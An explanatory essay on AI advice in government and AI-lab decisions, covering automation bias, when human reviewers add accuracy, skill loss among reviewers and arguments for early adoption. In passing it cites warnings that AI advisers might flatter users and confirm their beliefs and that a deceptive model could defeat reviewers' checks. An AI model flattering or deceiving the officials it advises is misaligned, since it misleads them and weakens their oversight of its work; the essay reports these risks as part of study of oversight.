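# AI advice in government and AI-lab decisions: when it improves them, when it entrenches errors, and how much human review they need

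## What it means for AI to assist a decision, and for a decision to improve

An advisory system is software that scores, ranks, summarises, drafts or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Pilots and doctors have worked with such software for decades. Government offices now use it to pick out benefit claims for review and to draft rulings. AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, use their own products in their work. The newer systems are often language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise, answer questions and, given tools, carry out tasks. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve the output before it takes effect.

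For example, a welfare officer might have to decide whether to stop a man's disability payments. His file is sixty pages long. Her screen shows a half-page summary of it, written by a language model, and a risk score of 82 out of 100, which estimates how likely it is that the office is paying him the wrong amount. She can open the full file, but she has thirty more cases to get through that day.

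The officer is fictional, but real offices are buying or testing similar software. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for staff to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that staff will make every decision on those cases. US states are spending millions of dollars on AI that checks food-benefit applications for mistakes before benefits are paid, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes the systems as untested. A manager at an AI lab who reads an AI-written summary of safety tests before approving a release would be in a similar position to the officer.

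A key decision is one that is costly to reverse or that affects many people. Stopping the man's payments is a key decision, as is detaining someone or releasing an AI model. Setting the score above which the office reviews everybody also counts, because it affects thousands of claimants, but picking one claim for a routine review does not.

### The stages of a decision

A standard way to break down such decisions comes from engineering research on automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observe that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. They separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

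In the welfare office, gathering evidence means picking this man's claim out of thousands and fetching payment records, medical letters and old correspondence, all of which software can do. The score and the summary are part of the analysis. At the choosing stage, a system can recommend that the officer stop the payments, or it can open the form with "stop" already ticked. Acting means sending the letter and halting the transfer, which software can do as soon as the officer clicks. So the statement "a person makes the decision" may be true only of the third stage, choosing, in an office that has automated nearly everything else.

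AI systems used in government do different amounts of the work behind a decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city where caseworkers consult Avola, a program that encodes the eligibility rules of welfare law, and then make their own determination. Nevada has been testing a tool that does more. It reviews everything from an unemployment-appeal hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee who hears the appeal must sign. The Nevada Independent reports that in tests the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency says it has fixed both faults. A referee who knows the law might catch a wrong citation, but would find it harder to notice that a document had been missed, because nothing in the draft would point to it.

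### What happens before the final choice

An official who only picks the final option may have less left to decide than it seems. Tony Bader, a company co-founder, makes this point about businesses in *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), where he writes that by the time a manager clicks "approve", the software has ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. His opinion article does not measure the effect, but it is easy to see how it would work on the officer's screen. If the score sorts her queue, she sees this man's case because his score is high, and she never sees the case of a claimant whose score is wrongly low. If the form opens with "stop" ticked, she has to take an extra step, and perhaps write a justification, to keep his payments going.

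Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that some of the influence comes even earlier, from the choice of what to measure. That choice turns need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability. The most important fact about the man may be that he cannot manage without the money, but a score for payment errors leaves that out.

There is some direct evidence that AI summaries can be biased. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman had language models summarise care notes. According to *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, he took 617 real records, changed only the pronouns and other gendered words, and gave both versions to the same model with the same instructions, so any systematic difference between the summaries had to come from the person's apparent sex. Google's Gemma emphasised physical and mental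 health more when the record was about a man, and used blunter words, such as saying that a man "is disabled" where a woman "has health needs". Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. Both models are now old, and the study did not examine decisions about care, but a worker who saw only the Gemma summary could not have known that anything was missing.

Human colleagues also leave things out when they summarise a file. But if one model writes every summary in the office, a slant that would have affected one clerk's cases can affect every case.

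Rule-makers have trouble with this too. The US government requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI uses, defined as those whose output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, argues in the same article that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is easier to answer for the officer, because the score is plainly part of how she decides, while whether it is the principal basis depends on how she weighed it in her mind.

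### Relying on advice well and badly

Automation bias is following wrong automated advice (a commission error) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). The officer makes a commission error if she stops the man's payments because of his score of 82, when the score is that high only because somebody else's earnings ended up on his record. She makes an omission error if the summary leaves out a letter from his hospital and she never looks beyond it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues that attributes both errors to people's habit of using the automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information themselves.

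*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both forms in an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group without the software.

People who make a wrong decision after wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided, so not every such decision is automation bias. A stricter measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from earlier medical research, counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

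The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice because it is automated or because the person has seen the system err. False alarms often cause this, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes of automation in general. An officer who has watched the score flag a dozen blameless claimants may ignore the next flag even though it is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets, puts more weight on automation bias than on aversion at present, arguing that AI errors now tend to look plausible. Appropriate reliance avoids both faults by accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People can also fail at this through selective adherence, where they follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes.

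An override is a reviewer's departure from what the system recommended. Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), claims processors can override their rating software's warnings when these do not reflect the evidence or current policy. The VA inspector general's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) reports 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024. Staff may have been correcting the software's mistakes or carelessly dismissing valid warnings, and only examining the cases can show which. The count also excludes omission errors, because in those cases the system gave no warning to override.

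In an independent check, a person forms a judgement from the evidence in the case, not from the AI's account of it. The officer makes such a check if she reads the man's medical letters and then compares her view with the summary. Rereading the summary does not count, however long she takes. The order also matters. *Trusting the Tool* reports earlier findings that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance.

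Without such checks, a mistake can become entrenched, meaning that it keeps recurring because the arrangements that should reveal and correct it do not work. Software readily repeats mistakes. VA OIG (2026) examined a system that extracts data from scanned documents and applies fixed rules to survivors' claims for death benefits, and warned that defects in the rules "will continue to recur". Of an estimated 8,100 automated decisions, at least 8,000 had at least one legal or procedural deficiency in the decision or the letter to the claimant. This system automated decisions rather than advising an official, and one check did work, since the inspector found the fault. The error would have been entrenched if no inspector had found it or if nobody had heeded the findings.

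### Three baselines for "better"

Suppose the office finds that officers who see the score and the summary make fewer mistakes than officers who do not. Whether this means the system works depends on the comparison.

A decision made with AI can be compared with two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. If the person does better with the AI than without it, that is augmentation. If the pair beats the better of the two working separately, that is synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. When the task was to classify pictures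 of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, which is both. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to ignore the AI.

The hotel pattern is the more common one. The 2024 review pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, using a measure called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of person and AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, and got 0.53 and −0.35. AI agents did the searching, reading and extracting for the update, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each step, so its exact figures warrant some caution. The results also vary a great deal from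 study to study, so an average is a poor guide to any particular office. But the two reviews agree on the direction of both differences, despite using different methods and studies.

Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone, which matters for interpreting almost everything else in this field. More than nine in ten results could therefore have shown a gain on the first baseline but not a loss on the second.

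The third baseline is the best available process. An office has more options than the officer alone, the software alone, or the officer looking at the software's output. It could let the software clear simple claims and leave the hard ones to the officer, show her the software's score only after she has read the file, or spend the licence fee on another officer. In an invented example, the officer alone judges 80 claims in 100 correctly, the software alone 85, and the two together 84. If reading the file before seeing the score would have brought her to 90, the current arrangement gets four more claims right than the officer alone, one fewer than the software alone, and six fewer than the best available process.

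Researchers seldom measure this third comparison. In the 2024 review, only three experiments were designed to give people and AI separate parts of the task. Their average effect on synergy was positive (0.22), but it came from four results and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Vaccaro and colleagues' update, dividing the labour was associated with larger augmentation and synergy, though they call this analysis exploratory.

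Staffing changes can complicate even the first baseline, the officer's own performance before AI. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports a congresswoman's complaint that the Department of Veterans Affairs has lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 while it brings in AI. If the officer gets the software and also takes on half of a departed colleague's cases, a comparison with her earlier performance no longer isolates the software's effect.

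### Fairness, reasons and accountability

A loss on the second baseline is not enough reason for the office to remove the officer. Law or ethics may rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, and people want more from a public decision than accuracy.

Fairness also matters in judging whether a decision has improved. A tool can find more wrong payments overall while its false alarms mostly affect one group. According to IBTimes UK, the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that earlier tools at the Department for Work and Pensions disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The lab also found that only 21% of the department's reviews turn up a payment error. Reviews that find no error still burden the people under review.

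The quality of a decision also depends on the reasons given for it. In the inspector general's study of death benefits, the evidence mostly supported granting the claim, so the system did well by a simple count of outcomes. But its decisions and letters summarised the evidence incompletely and left out findings in the claimant's favour. A claimant who wants to contest a decision needs an accurate account of what it rested on. This matters more where an appeal court has to defer on the facts. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo in 2024 that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the appeal referee's on questions of fact. If a referee relied on something the AI had invented, the court might be unable to overturn the ruling. De Troya and colleagues, working with city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups, also listed being unable to contest a wrongful decision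 as a hazard of the Dutch system.

Accountability seems to be the easiest standard for a human in the loop to meet, because someone always signs the decision. Bader replies that a signature shows who answers for the decision but not who shaped it. If the officer had thirty cases and no time to open the file, holding her responsible for the wrong earnings record would do little to help the next claimant.

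### How far the practice has spread

The best public count of a government's AI uses comes from the United States. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Agencies marked 445 of them as high-impact, and more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The total is a rough guide because, as FedScoop points out, it includes pilots and retired systems and leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Some of the growth also comes from fuller reporting, which was the main reason NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425. AI labs measure how much of their own code and research their models produce, not how many decisions the models inform.

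Officials disagree about whether human review can keep pace. The Department of Veterans Affairs says a trained employee decides every disability claim. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the resources were gone (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a human in the loop only if they had minimal privileges and were continuously monitored.

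Several kinds of evidence bear on whether advisory systems improve decisions, and each has limits. Theory can establish when a reviewer has anything to add, if its assumptions hold. In laboratory experiments, researchers control whether the advice is right, but the tasks are artificial and the participants are often not officials. Experiments with civil servants, soldiers and security experts address the second problem better than the first. Field studies of courts and child protection offices examine real cases, where the right answer is often unknowable. Trials and audits of language models in government offices are closest to current technology. Public inquiries show in detail how automated benefit systems went wrong, but they don't cover systems that worked. Comparisons between organisations can show the influence of culture, though there are few cases to compare. The main evidence on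 AI labs is the data and documents they publish about themselves.

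## Theory: when a human reviewer adds to or subtracts from AI advice

A reviewer can change the accuracy of a yes-or-no decision only by overturning a wrong output, which makes the decision right, or a correct one, which makes it wrong. Whether she helps depends on how many wrong and correct outputs reach her and what share of each she overturns.

### The accuracy condition

Suppose the welfare office's software recommends either stopping or continuing each claimant's payments, and is right with probability *a*. The officer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct recommendations. The decisions that end up right are the correct recommendations she leaves alone plus the wrong ones she overturns:

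accuracy with review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without her, accuracy is simply *a*. Subtracting that leaves a gain of (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, which is positive only if

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the software is correct, which are 4 to 1 at 80% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%. The left-hand side is how many times more likely the officer is to override a wrong recommendation than a correct one. If she catches 40% of errors and overrides 3% of correct recommendations, the ratio is about 13. The results for every 1,000 cases are as follows.

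| Accuracy of the software alone | Errors it makes | Errors she catches | Correct outputs she overrides | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 93% | 70 | 28 | 28 | 93.0% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 94.15% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 30 | 96.4% |

The officer is equally careful in every row. She stops helping once the AI is about 93% accurate, because there are fewer errors for her to catch and more correct recommendations for her to wrongly override. At 99% accuracy, if she still caught 40% of the errors, she could wrongly override at most about 4 in every 1,000 correct recommendations and still break even.

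The condition compares the reviewer-software pair with the software alone, so a reviewer who doesn't meet it may still do better with the software than without it, as people did in the hotel-review experiment.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for *c* and *f*. It assumes that a person keeps her answer when the AI agrees with her, so only disagreements matter. The officer catches an error when she judges the case correctly and sticks to her view. She wrongly overrides the software when she misjudges the case and rejects correct advice. Suppose that she is right 80% of the time on her own, keeps a correct view 80% of the time when the software contradicts it, and accepts correct advice a third of the time when she is wrong. The last two figures are close to the averages that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Then *c* is 0.8 × 0.8, or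 0.64, and *f* is 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.13. Her ratio is 4.8, so she stops adding accuracy once the software is more than 83% accurate, only three points above her own score. This estimate favours her, because it assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

### Why better software makes review harder

A reviewer has to become more discerning as the software improves, but there are reasons to expect reviewers to become less so. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues for limits on how much AI output people have to supervise, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of faults when faults are rare. It adds that higher volume can cancel out a gain in accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications reaching an agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

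Paying reviewers to be careful gets more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who can either submit the AI's answer unchecked or work harder for a better chance of catching an error. If her employer pays a bonus for each correct answer, effort earns her extra money only when the AI was wrong. If the AI's error rate halves, the bonus has to double to make the same effort worthwhile. As errors approach zero, the necessary bonus grows without limit. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a similar result the human-AI contracting paradox, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes for a general audience in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In their model, a firm may prefer a less reliable AI because its staff will stay alert when using it. These results depend on how the employer pays, and a rule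 that rewards something besides accuracy might avoid the problem.

Another option is to review only the claims where the software is uncertain. Software that is 95% accurate on average might be 99% accurate on the four-fifths of claims where it is confident and 79% accurate on the rest. Our officer would lower accuracy on the confident claims and raise it on the others. If she reviewed only the uncertain fifth, overall accuracy would be 96.2%, against 95% with no review and 94.15% with review of every claim. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a policy of this kind from experimental data. It found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and that the best arrangement automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones. It estimates that also showing people the AI's prediction adds almost nothing under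 this arrangement. The policy's weakness is that nobody reviews the cases where the software is confident but wrong.

### When errors differ in cost

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for many key decisions. If the office stops the man's payments by mistake, he could lose his home, while continuing them by mistake for another month costs the office some money.

The condition changes when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. If letting through an AI error does *K* times as much harm as a wrong override, review is worth having when *K* × *c*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). With software that is right 95% of the time, our officer's review is worthwhile once *K* is above about 1.4, even though it lowers accuracy. Review can also be worthwhile when AI errors are rare but catastrophic. If the system were right 999 times in 1,000, her review would lower accuracy from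 99.9% to 96.9%, but it would still be worthwhile if an AI error were more than about 75 times as harmful as a wrong override. Releasing a dangerous AI model could easily be more than 75 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a safe one.

That argument can justify almost any review, so it matters whether the reviewer actually catches catastrophic errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of ordinary mistakes may catch none of an unfamiliar kind, in which case no value of *K* can make the review worthwhile.

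A reviewer's *c* and *f* also depend on how suspicious the reviewer is. A more suspicious reviewer will catch more errors but also reject more good work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose automated checker has failed, leaving out-of-practice staff to find errors unaided. If the staff let their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, the share of errors they catch rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. The ratio of their catch rate to their false-alarm rate falls from 4.3 to 2.5, so the change looks like a mistake when judged by average accuracy, but it may be worthwhile where a missed error would do great harm.

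### Why independent reviewers matter

An office with one weak reviewer may add a second. If each catches 40% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so together they catch 64%. But if both rely on the same AI summary, and it leaves out the hospital letter that would have changed their minds, they are likely to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, the second reviewer catches only the errors the first caught, and the pair still catches 40%.

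Most offices probably fall between the two. Suppose half of the errors leave some trace in the summary, and each reviewer catches 80% of those and none of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 40% of all errors, as before, but two together catch only 48%, and even ten could not catch more than 50%. Having a reviewer open the original file would do more than adding any number of reviewers who read only the summary.

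A second reviewer also makes wrong overrides of her own. If either officer can overturn a recommendation and their wrong overrides are independent, *f* rises from 3% to 5.9%. With 80% accurate software and independent misses, adding the second officer still raises accuracy from 85.6% to 88.1%. With 95% accurate software, adding her lowers accuracy further, to 92.6%.

Reviewers stay independent if they have evidence that did not come through the AI system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline whose risk tool had sometimes displayed miscalculated scores. Staff had other sources of information and were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong. But seeing an AI's answer can also lead people to adopt its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw the model's suggestions on difficult questions adopted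 the wrong ones 61% of the time.

Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that is the decision, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three. The researchers recombined judgements that people had already made without AI, and estimated that the method would be more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed the second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

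Their data also show that independent review has limits, because some cases mislead people and software alike. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the person only 47% of the time, even though the tiebreaker had not seen the AI's answer. The 64% figure for two reviewers is therefore probably optimistic, even when they work independently.

### Bainbridge's ironies

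The calculations so far treat the reviewer's skill as fixed, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it is likely to fall. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers ran the process and people watched for trouble. She observes that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including the abnormal situations nobody planned for. The operator needs more skill than average to handle those situations but has less, because the computer now does the routine work through which operators used to learn.

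Bainbridge describes how physical control skills fade without use and knowledge of how the plant behaves becomes harder to recall. A newcomer who has only watched never builds up that knowledge properly. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a feel for its current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

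In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argues that people are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. She cites vigilance experiments showing that even a motivated person cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also argues that the monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has no good basis for judging which of those decisions to reject.

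An office that gives people only the uncertain cases has a version of this problem. Its staff get practice on hard claims but no longer see the ordinary ones, from which they would learn what a normal claim looks like. Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience.

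Recent economic models quantify the same point. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm deciding how much work to route through its staff, knowing that this lowers output today but preserves skills it may need when the AI fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a related model to calculate the smallest share of cases people must handle to keep their skill constant. In the basic version, staff learn only from cases where the AI fails. Suppose that skill grows through those cases ten times as fast as it fades without work. If the AI fails in 20% of cases, people must handle a third of the workload to maintain their skill. At a 5% failure rate they must handle two-thirds, and at 1% about nine-tenths. The exact shares depend on rates of learning and forgetting that I invented, but the required share rises as failures become rarer unless checking a correct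 output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

Gan and Gan argue that a cost-conscious organisation with a better checker will rationally invest less in human skill, because that skill is less valuable while the checker works. In their illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Retraining narrows the gap to 6 points within ten periods, but it doesn't help with decisions made before then.

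These numbers come from a model, and the empirical evidence is thinner. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI. The share in which doctors detected precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. Changes in the mix of patients or in doctors' effort could explain some of the drop. Some regulators already try to prevent the loss of skills. To stay active, a licensed US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. None of the arrangements these papers describe has a comparable rule requiring benefits officers to decide a certain number of claims unaided.

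### How errors feed themselves

An office has to know *a*, *c* and *f* to use the accuracy condition, but its own records can mislead it. Suppose it measures the software's accuracy by how often the final decision matches the recommendation. If the software is 80% accurate, our officer accepts 776 correct recommendations and 120 wrong ones in every 1,000. That makes 896 matches, so the software appears almost 90% accurate. It would appear 100% accurate if she grew tired and approved everything.

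The problem gets worse when the next version of the software is trained on those decisions, because the 120 errors she missed are treated as correct answers. If the errors were random, training might average them out. But if the software regularly attributed one person's earnings to another with a similar name, the next version could learn to treat such claimants as overpaid. A new officer who checked its advice against past decisions would find many that agreed with it.

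Choosing which claims to review can have the same effect, even if nobody approves a wrong recommendation. The office finds wrong payments only in the claims it reviews, and it chooses those by score. Claimants whose scores are wrongly low never come up for review, so their records contain no known errors, and the next model scores them low again. Claimants whom the office reviews heavily will have more known errors than others with the same true error rate.

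More experience may not fix this. *Managing the Human Fallback* and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) both describe de Véricourt and Gürkan's mathematical result that a person supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than she is. One cause is verification bias, which arises when only some decisions reveal the truth. The other is that supervisors do not experiment enough with the alternative. To learn whether the machine is better, an office needs some outcomes that did not depend on the AI's advice, for instance from full reviews of randomly chosen claims.

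### The case for adopting AI anyway

Without help, officials may make some decisions too late or not at all. The comparison so far, between a decision with AI advice and the same decision without it, leaves out this possibility. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, begins its case for adoption with it.

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the US government will be unable to oversee companies that use AI far better than it does. AI firms and their systems could take consequential actions that regulators do not understand or even notice. Agencies without their own expertise would depend on those firms for advice about the technology, which would give the firms influence over the rules. If AI progress accelerates, a government that stays two years behind will fall further behind in capability every year.

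Her most interesting argument is that caution is a reason to adopt AI early. An agency that holds back now may be postponing adoption until a crisis, when it will have the least time to test and the least power to bargain with suppliers. Gradual adoption lets it build expertise and find faults while the stakes are lower. Her evidence of slow uptake dates from April 2025. Federal agencies have since listed many more uses of AI, though that does not show whether they are catching up with the firms.

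In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would have less time to decide but would not think any faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse propose helping them with AI forecasters, tools that check arguments, and AI policy advisers that anticipate the effects of laws. They also want civil servants in sensitive posts, who could not easily use the best models at the time, to get access and training before they need it.

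MacAskill and Moorhouse think officials should leave some problems until later AI systems can give better advice, but not others. Someone could use a moderately capable AI to seize power before a better one exists to prevent it. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms may last. New institutions take years to build. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power that advanced AI brings to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever had already won would have no reason to share.

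How persuasive this is depends on whether progress will be that fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such an explosion is more likely than not this century, and that much of the preparation would waste little if they are wrong. I find the argument for building expertise early stronger than the argument that the advice will be good. An agency can score an AI's forecasts to estimate how often it is right, but it can't do that for advice on a treaty it will sign only once. The case for trusting such advice depends heavily on MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that trust earned on checkable questions could carry over to the others.

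Both Forethought papers also warn about doing this badly. Vaintrob worries that whoever controls the government's AI systems could use them to subvert independent decisions, and that agencies might trade reliability for efficiency. Vaintrob also warns that automated military processes could escalate conflicts, that rival states might speed up their own adoption in response, and that even steady adoption could dull officials' sense of the risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI advisers might flatter their users and confirm what they already believe. Politicians already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and ideological conformity, so they may well choose AI advisers the same way.

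In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that governments with trustworthy AI advisers could recognise shared dangers and coordinate against them. He wants the advisers to share methods of reasoning so that each side can trust the other's conclusions. He concedes that the advice may be too hard to verify, and that AI companies have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks. Shared methods would also make the advisers' errors correlated. If every government's adviser reasons in the same way, a flaw in one is likely to be a flaw in all, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

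Vaintrob recommends that governments hire technical staff, test systems in-house and concentrate on a few strong safeguards, rather than simply speed up or slow down. Clumsy safeguards take up effort and can give an appearance of safety without fixing the problem. She also wants backup plans that keep qualified people ready to step in when an automated system fails. On Bainbridge's account, those people will be ready only if the agency keeps giving them real cases to decide.

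## Laboratory experiments on people who receive AI advice

In a laboratory, researchers know which pieces of advice are wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch and how many correct answers those people reject, which is rarely possible in a real office.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers for their 2024 review and kept the 74 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, range from classifying images to writing code. Hedges' g puts results from these different tasks on one scale. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, the average loss of 0.23 would mean that people with AI scored 2.3 points below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gain of 0.64 over people alone would be 6.4 points.

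The averages hide large differences between kinds of experiment. The table shows how the combination did against the better of person and AI.

| Experiments | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
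| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance, though the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can take over, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each make the whole decision. An official who drafts a ruling with AI is both creating and deciding, and the drafting may affect the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the text and their opinions moved towards the views it suggested.

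The results in the table differ most by whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. When the AI was better, people using it did worse than the AI alone, but they also improved the most over people working without it (0.74).

In the fake-review task, people alone judged 550 of every 1,000 hotel reviews correctly, the AI 730, and people with the AI 690. People with the AI did worse than the AI alone because they changed 40 more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, the AI was equally accurate, but people with the AI got 900 of every 1,000 right, so they must have corrected at least 170 of its 270 mistakes (63%). People could do the bird task well unaided, but on hotel reviews they did only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling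 the AI.

These systems predate current language models. An experiment published by June 2023 could hardly have used GPT-4, which came out that March, so the sizes of the effects should not be assumed to hold for an office using AI in 2026. The direction of the effects is also less certain than it looks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the update that Vaccaro's team published in 2026, which covers generative AI, found a somewhat larger loss against the better party. The gap between the last two rows of the table probably matters more now, because better models outperform people on more tasks.

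### Judging an AI that is usually right

Modern language models are often mostly correct about subjects their reviewers know little about. Recchia and colleagues tested this situation in two experiments. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that it was right on three out of four. The questions covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an artificial language, subjects in which few participants would already know the answers.

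In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good answers from bad. In 72 cases, a participant ended with the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the questioning. In 40 others, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other, or on one that is deliberately deceptive.

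The second experiment gave reviewers far better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers made an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Our welfare officer, with thirty cases in an eight-hour day, would have at most 16 minutes for each. The freelancers' final answers were right about 74% of the time, which is no better than if they had accepted GPT-4's answers without checking them.

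The freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The same happened among those offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and a reader who confirms one of them may trust the whole answer more.

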